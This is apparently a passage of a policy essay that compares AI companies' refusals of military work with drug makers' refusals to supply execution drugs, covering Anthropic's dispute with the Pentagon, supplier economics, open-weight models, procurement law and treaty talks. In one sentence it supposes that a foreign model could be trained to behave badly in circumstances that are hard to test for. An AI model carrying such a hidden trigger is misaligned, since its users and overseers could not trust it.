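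In response to the charge of being undemocratic, Wiblin argued that democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security, but doesn't require every person and company to supply whatever those leaders want, on the government's terms, "on pain of destruction". Luckey had conflated the two. Wiblin associated such compulsion with China and North Korea, though he accepted that a supplier's moral qualms might be a reasonable ground for the department to end the contract. His distinction answers the objection in ordinary cases, where the state can buy elsewhere, but justifying a sole supplier's refusal requires a further argument.

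Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies limit the military's use of their products as favoured letting the military use them freely. This is his weakest point. A poll lacks the authority of an election, and judging refusals by public opinion would count against the drug makers, who refused while most Americans supported the death penalty. A right to refuse is also of little use to dissenters if it lapses whenever the majority disagrees with them.

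A commenter on Wiblin's transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that many people had become uncritical supporters of Anthropic because the government was so plainly in the wrong. The warning is fair, because the government may have punished Anthropic unjustly even if the company had drawn its limits in the wrong place.

### Conscience, trust and expertise

The most familiar argument for refusing is conscience. People who believe an act is wrong should not have to perform it, even if it is lawful and popular. This applies most clearly to individuals. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which it was founded. A company whose staff joined because of that purpose has some claim to act on it. But managers decide what a company's values are and can change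 them, as Google's did in 2025. Conscience also justifies only refusing to take part, not blocking another supplier.

A second argument concerns public trust. Patients tell doctors things they would hide from a police officer, and a doctor who helps carry out executions may lose their confidence. Many people now ask chatbots about their health, money and marriages. If they thought the company running the chatbot was helping officials search Americans' records, some would probably hold back, though how many is uncertain. Trust is therefore a better reason to refuse domestic surveillance than to refuse to supply a weapon for use abroad, since supplying the weapon might even make a company more popular at home.

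A third reason is expertise. The people who build a tool may know that it is unfit for a particular job. Amodei's technical objection to fully autonomous weapons drew on such knowledge, and even an officer who shares none of Anthropic's values has reason to listen to it. But Amodei also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The department did not accept the offer, but if the research had succeeded, it would have removed that objection.

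Professionals who make claims about a system's reliability have to compare it with the alternative, which is usually a tired or frightened person. They also need new evidence for each model, and the customer can run its own tests. Objections based on conscience or public trust do not depend on such tests. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will still think so if the machine rarely makes mistakes, and a surveillance system that works better may frighten the public more.

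### Would refusals help rival states?

Thompson ended his article by arguing that America's adversaries will certainly develop autonomous weapons, so the United States will have to move in the same direction. Engineers in an authoritarian state may have no safe way to refuse to build them. If engineers in open societies do refuse, the countries that respect conscience could end up with weaker armies.

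This objection matters less when someone else replaces the refuser. Other companies were ready to replace Anthropic, so the lasting loss to American forces was probably small. The objection would be much stronger if every leading company had refused. Pointing to replacements is a somewhat awkward defense of refusal, though, because a refusal that barely affects the military's capabilities usually does little to restrain it.

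It also applies unevenly. A ban on unreliable weapons may help the side that adopts it, because such weapons can hit the wrong targets. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans gives very little help to a foreign army. A government that punishes suppliers for stating their limits may discourage other firms from military work, which would also help its rivals.

Denying rivals the best chips is another way to stay ahead, and Amodei favours it. Thompson opposes it, arguing that China has less reason to leave Taiwan's factories standing if it cannot buy advanced chips from Taiwan. But he admits that his preferred policy makes adversaries more likely to get autonomous weapons soon. The two therefore disagree partly about which risk to run, and a person can take the rivalry seriously without thinking that suppliers must accept every lawful use.

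### A hard case

Suppose Congress has expressly authorised a drone that selects and attacks military vehicles in cities without a person approving each strike. Most voters support it, and in careful trials it kills a third fewer bystanders than human crews do. But the company with the best AI model for the drone refuses to supply it.

The argument from expertise no longer applies, unless the company knows of a fault that the trials missed, which it should then disclose. The argument from trust is also weak, since most of the public approves, though foreign customers may not. The argument from conscience remains, because some of the company's engineers may sincerely believe that only a person should decide to kill another person, regardless of the numbers.

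The harm from respecting that belief depends on how long it takes to replace the model. If human crews would kill 90 bystanders in a year and the drones would kill 60, a refusal that delayed the drones by a year would lead to 30 more deaths. If a rival could supply an equally good model in two months, the refusal would lead to about five. These figures assume that the number of strikes stays the same. If safer strikes led commanders to order 50% more of them, the drones would also kill 90 people, so the company could reasonably ask whether strikes would increase before deciding.

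If a rival can replace the company in two months, the company may refuse, provided it gives notice and does not delay its replacement. Five deaths are grave, but the state can avoid most of the harm without forcing anyone to build a weapon. If no rival can replace the company for a year, its refusal becomes a veto over a decision that Congress and the voters have made, and conscience is a weak defence for a corporation in that position. Congress could then fairly require it to license the model for payment, while leaving individual engineers free to decline the work. People who think no company should ever have to help with killing would have to accept the 30 deaths that result from that rule.

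## Which lessons from executions carry over to AI?

South Carolina went 13 years without an execution, largely because it could not buy lethal injection drugs, but the Department of War moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude in roughly seven months. Much of the difference arises because several companies sell AI models of similar quality, and a model that the military has already installed keeps working after its maker objects. The execution record is more useful as a guide to what keeps suppliers united in refusing, because drug makers' refusals lasted best when the same laws, investors and campaigners put pressure on all of them.

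### How the two cases compare

| Feature | Execution drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One American maker of thiopental in 2010; 25 approved makers of possible execution drugs by 2016 | Anthropic, and at least six American companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms or similar ones |
| Substitutes | Other drugs, compounding pharmacies, nitrogen, firing squads | Rival models, open-weight models, simpler software, human analysts |
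| Revenue at stake | A few vials of drugs that hospitals buy in bulk | Contracts of up to $200 million, plus business with other agencies and contractors |
| Used up or kept | Used up, and expires on the shelf | An installed copy keeps running but falls behind newer models |
| Supplier's view of the use | Can trace sales unless the state hides its source | None for Claude Gov; some on a supplier's own servers |
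| Foreign law | Italy, Britain and the European Union restricted supply | No comparable limit on American companies |
| Courts | Prisoners can challenge the method beforehand | Suppliers can challenge how the government treats them |
| Secrecy | Hides the suppliers | Hides most of the uses |
| Urgency | An execution can wait for years | A war may not wait |

Drug makers could refuse to supply executions unusually easily because prisons bought so little from them. An AI company that turns down the Pentagon may also lose work from other agencies and from contractors, as Anthropic feared. AI companies will therefore probably refuse less often than drug makers did, even if their convictions are just as strong.

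Prisons hide the suppliers they use for executions, but the Pentagon names many of its AI suppliers, so campaigners can put pressure on an AI company by name. Prisons also announce their executions, whereas the Pentagon hides most of what it does with its suppliers' models, so campaigners rarely have a particular air strike or surveillance programme to object to.

Court oversight is probably the most important part of the execution example that doesn't carry over to AI. Two anaesthesiologists were able to stop a California execution because a judge had made their presence a condition of using the three drugs. Nobody gets a hearing before an air strike, and people under surveillance seldom find out in time to sue. The lawsuits over Claude were about the government's treatment of Anthropic and didn't require a judge to decide whether the military was using AI humanely.

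### One willing supplier is enough

A state usually needs only one willing supplier, so a refusal stops it only if every other supplier refuses too. If *n* suppliers decide independently and each refuses with probability *p*, the chance that all of them refuse is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each supplier refuses | 1 supplier | 3 suppliers | 6 suppliers | 25 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.016 | Almost 0 |
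| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

If six suppliers are each 90% likely to refuse, the chance that all six refuse is about 53%. If each is 50% likely to refuse, the chance falls to about 1.6%. For a 90% chance that all six refuse, each would have to be about 98% likely to refuse.

All 25 approved drug manufacturers refused to sell to prisons for executions. If they had decided independently, and each had been 90% likely to refuse, the chance of all 25 refusing would have been only about 7%. This suggests that they had almost nothing to gain from the sales or that they were responding to the same pressures, and both seem to be true.

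A shared rule raises the chance that every supplier refuses much more than stronger individual resolve does. Suppose there is an even chance that a government with authority over all six suppliers forbids the sale. If it does, each supplier complies with probability 0.99. If it does not, each refuses with probability 0.5. The chance that all six refuse is then (0.5 × 0.94) + (0.5 × 0.016), or about 0.48. With no prospect of a ban, a campaign that raised each supplier's probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.7 would bring the chance that all six refuse to only 0.12. To match 0.48, the campaign would have to raise each supplier's probability to 0.88.

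The moral marketplace that Gibson and Lain described depended partly on legal rules. Britain's export ban and the European permit rules applied to manufacturers even if their boards had no objection to supplying drugs for executions.

In AI, the government with the most authority over the suppliers is also the customer. The "any lawful use" clause and the threat of a supply-chain risk designation apply to all suppliers at once, as an export law would, but push them towards selling. If this pressure cut each supplier's probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability that all of them would refuse would fall from 0.53 to 0.016.

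The model leaves out how suppliers react to each other. One company's refusal may embarrass the rest into refusing, or it may give them a chance to win the business, as it did for OpenAI in February. Strümke and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which a company that holds back alone may fall behind competitors that don't. The model also treats every supplier as equally good, although a state may have to accept a worse product when the best supplier refuses.

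### How long does a refusal last?

When a refusal only delays the state, the interruption lasts roughly as long as it takes to find and install a replacement, minus the time the state can manage with what it already has. A prison whose drugs have expired has to wait until it finds a new supply. The Department of War kept using Claude during the roughly seven months it took to switch, so it may have had hardly any interruption.

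A replacement supplier needs security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting. Engineers then have to test the new model and connect it to military software, and staff have to learn how it behaves. The White House wants to make replacement faster. Its June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can bring in several vendors quickly, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A department with three approved models already running could drop one almost at once.

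Delay can still be useful if someone else acts in the meantime. In Ohio, the drug shortage postponed executions until a federal judge criticised the method and the governor stopped them. Congress writes a defence bill every year, so a delay of several months might give legislators time to respond.

Anthropic's refusal may have helped in that way without interrupting anything. It became public in February, and by mid-June senators had introduced several bills on military AI. Liang links the senators' interest to unease about the Pentagon's changes to its AI policies. The publicity probably mattered more to legislators than any operational difficulty the refusal caused.

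### Open-weight models as a substitute

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its maker's cooperation. A military can use one much as a prison uses a compounding pharmacy, to get a version of the product without the leading manufacturers' conditions. The maker's licence may prohibit some uses, but the maker has no practical way to enforce it on a classified network.

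The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of many tests, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026.

That figure may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Even ten months is a short time in military purchasing.

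The Pentagon would probably not trust a Chinese model with its secrets, since the maker could have trained it to behave badly in circumstances that are hard to test for. Without Chinese models it would have fewer to choose from, so the gap between the best models and those it could use might be wider. Even so, if every leading American company refused, the military could probably use AI about as good as the best of a year or so earlier.

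Open-weight models weaken refusals more than compounding pharmacies do. A pharmacy has to agree to supply each new batch and may stop once its role becomes public, as Texas's supplier did in 2013. The maker of an open-weight model decides once, when it publishes the model, and cannot take back copies if it changes its mind. If it stops releasing new versions, the old ones will fall further behind, but a model good enough to sort through phone records this year will still be able to do so next year.

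### Can a military build its own?

Money would not be the main obstacle for the United States. The defence bill that the House passed in July would authorise $1.15 trillion (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Even a $5 billion project would take less than 0.5% of that.

Skilled researchers are harder to hire. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, well below what AI companies pay even fairly inexperienced specialists. A defence contractor can pay more, but it would still be competing with the leading laboratories for researchers, many of whom dislike weapons work. If the government built its own model, it would depend less on Anthropic or Google but more on firms like Nvidia for chips, and probably on private companies for data centres too.

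A military does not need a leading model for every purpose, though. In 2017, a small program that recognises vehicles in drone footage was unusual enough that the Pentagon wanted Google's help, but any competent contractor can build one now. A small drone has limited power and may lose its radio link, so the software that guides it to a target has to be fairly compact. Large general-purpose models are more useful for reading intelligence, planning operations and searching records about whole populations. Refusals by the leading AI companies may therefore have the least effect on the software most directly involved in killing.

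The administration seems to have left room for government-built systems. A summary of NSPM-11 by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, mentions cases where commercial products are unsuitable "for security or mission reasons". For now, though, its main policy is to buy commercial models quickly.

### States without independent professions

Engineers in China have no independent professional body that could adopt a rule against weapons work and defend members who followed it. The Communist Party supervises professional associations, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese company that publicly refused a military contract on ethical grounds would risk losing much more than the contract. Some researchers may quietly choose other work, which the state can tolerate as long as enough others stay.

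Foreign professionals sometimes have influence where local ones don't. In a 2011 *Lancet* article, Arthur Caplan and colleagues called on journals and conferences to reject Chinese transplant research that used organs from executed prisoners. Chinese surgeons wanted to publish abroad, and some of their leaders wanted reform. China announced that it would stop using prisoners' organs from January 2015, although researchers have since disputed whether it did.

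A similar boycott could affect Chinese AI researchers who publish at international conferences, as the threat of one affected KAIST in South Korea. It would have much less effect on military laboratories that publish little. China also has leading AI companies, so its AI researchers need foreign colleagues less than its transplant surgeons did.

Foreign governments can restrict the goods that a state like China has to import for AI, mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. These controls don't depend on anyone there being free to refuse. However, they affect hospitals and universities as well as armies, and they serve the strategic interests of the governments that impose them, so they are only partly comparable to a professional refusal.

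### Conscience clauses in employment contracts

A conscience clause lets employees decline certain work without losing their jobs. American law already has one for federal executions, in section 3597 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Prison employees and contractors do not have to attend or take part in an execution if doing so would violate their moral or religious convictions. The Pentagon's 2019 rules on interrogation likewise make participation voluntary for psychologists.

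An AI company could offer its engineers the same protection, which is roughly what the organisers of the DeepMind union want. It would spare people like Sofia Liguori the choice between resigning and helping. But the federal clause did not stop the government from carrying out 13 executions in 2020 and 2021, probably because enough people were still willing to take part. Similarly, if a company has 1,000 suitable engineers and needs 50 for a weapons project, it can go ahead unless more than 950 decline. In the 2019 survey, 58% of AI researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. If the same share of the company's engineers felt this way and all of them declined, 420 would remain.

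Strümke and colleagues think the most stable approach would be to solve the problem among developers, because a company cannot be tempted to offer unethical work if nobody will do it. Their licensing scheme would bind all developers, whereas a conscience clause protects only those who already want to refuse. The clause is worth having for their sake, but it would probably restrain a company only if the objectors included a few people it could not replace.

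### Controls on deployment

Suppliers have more control over a model that runs on their own servers, which is why Microsoft could cut off an Israeli defence unit. A supplier could also ask for a licence that ends after a year, or the right to inspect a record of how officials used the model.

The American government has closed off the strongest of these controls, a supplier's power to withdraw a deployed model. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, suppliers now need official approval to do so. There is a risk that the company might use that power during a war, or that an enemy who broke into the company might use it.

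A less intrusive arrangement would let an inspector detect breaches but not stop the software. The inspector would have a security clearance, work for neither the supplier nor the operational command, and check a log kept by the military against the contract. The inspector could report serious breaches to Congress, and the supplier could then decide whether to sell the next version. Officials would have to agree to this in advance, and they are more likely to agree when they have few alternatives.

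### Joint refusals and antitrust law

Six companies would be most likely to refuse if they promised each other to do so. But competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may be breaking antitrust law, and ethical motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a rule in a professional ethics code that kept engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that a profession could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

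In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court appointments to defend poor people until the city raised their fees. The Court distinguished the case from a civil rights boycott of white merchants that it had protected in 1982, partly because the lawyers stood to gain financially. AI companies that jointly refused weapons work might do better than the lawyers, because they would be giving up money. However, the companies are competitors, whereas the civil rights boycotters were mostly customers, so it is uncertain how a court would treat them.

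Congress could remove some of this uncertainty. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Even if an exemption passed, it might not cover an agreement among companies to refuse the Pentagon. An administration that punished one company for refusing also has little reason to help several refuse together.

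Each drug maker set its own distribution controls, which was less risky than a mutual promise. Reprieve, which sold no drugs, told the companies what others had done. An independent body could play the same role for AI by publishing a standard for military sales, which each company would adopt or reject separately. Companies would lose the certainty of a mutual promise, and one that feared losing business to its rivals could still reject the standard.

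### Procurement law

Safe-harbour laws protect doctors who help with executions. A similar law for AI could protect suppliers that refuse. It could, for example, let a company state its limits before signing a contract and reserve supply-chain designations for suppliers that act covertly or in bad faith. In return, the supplier might have to give long notice before withdrawing.

Judge Lin's ruling in San Francisco is currently the closest thing to such protection. Gellis and Masnick (2026) note that she found violations of the First Amendment and due process, and also found the government's actions arbitrary and capricious under the law that governs federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit's ruling the following month, under the broader 2018 law, leaves a supplier that refuses much less secure.

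Current policy does the opposite. Under NSPM-11, officials must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum. They can do so for convenience, which usually means paying for work already done, or for default, which treats the company as having breached the contract and can make it liable for the extra cost of a replacement. Waivers last at most a year. Freedberg (2026) pointed out in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that a waiver would allow the National Security Agency to keep using Anthropic's Mythos.

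Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg that the memorandum came too late to affect the lawsuits but might give the administration a "do-over". The memorandum would be a stronger basis for ending a contract than the four-page memo behind the designation, because suppliers have now had notice of the rule.

A law that protected suppliers who refuse would mean they lost less by refusing, so they might refuse more often. It would not stop the department from buying elsewhere, and it should not if officials are to remain responsible for the military.

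### The defence bill

Under an "any lawful use" clause, a new statute changes what every supplier's model may do for the government, so Congress can achieve in one vote what six separate refusals probably could not. It has already taken a small step with section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which, according to Lawfare, gives it more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis.

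The rules the Senate's armed services committee approved in June for the 2027 act go much further. Liang reports that they would require that human operators can supervise an autonomous system and intervene or shut it down. The system would have to record how it selected targets. The committee would also put the department's existing review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

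The text has gaps. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than some rival Democratic bills. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but this text does not. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

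The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The version its armed services committee approved in June required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons but let it decide more of the details. By mid-October the Senate's version had not advanced beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On November 12, Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). No final version seems to have become law by early December. Just Security thought the act increasingly likely to include substantive rules on military AI, whereas Liang called the path of the Senate text uncertain.

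### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through November's review conference in Geneva, 98 states favoured a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

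When the conference ended on November 21, the countries had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to begin negotiating a rulebook. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

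The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. A united refusal by suppliers is unlikely because every supplier would have to take part, and consensus among countries is difficult for the same reason. If each of 128 countries were independently 99% likely to accept a proposal, it would still fail nearly three times out of four.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and let others join later, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and five European countries near Russia have recently left the landmine treaty. A treaty without the main military powers could still matter if its members stopped their own companies from supplying banned weapons, as Italy's demands and the British ban once cut off thiopental. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that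 print the most advanced chips, so in theory the Netherlands has more leverage over AI than Italy had over executions. But the Dutch rely on the American military for their defence, so it is hard to imagine them using that leverage against it.
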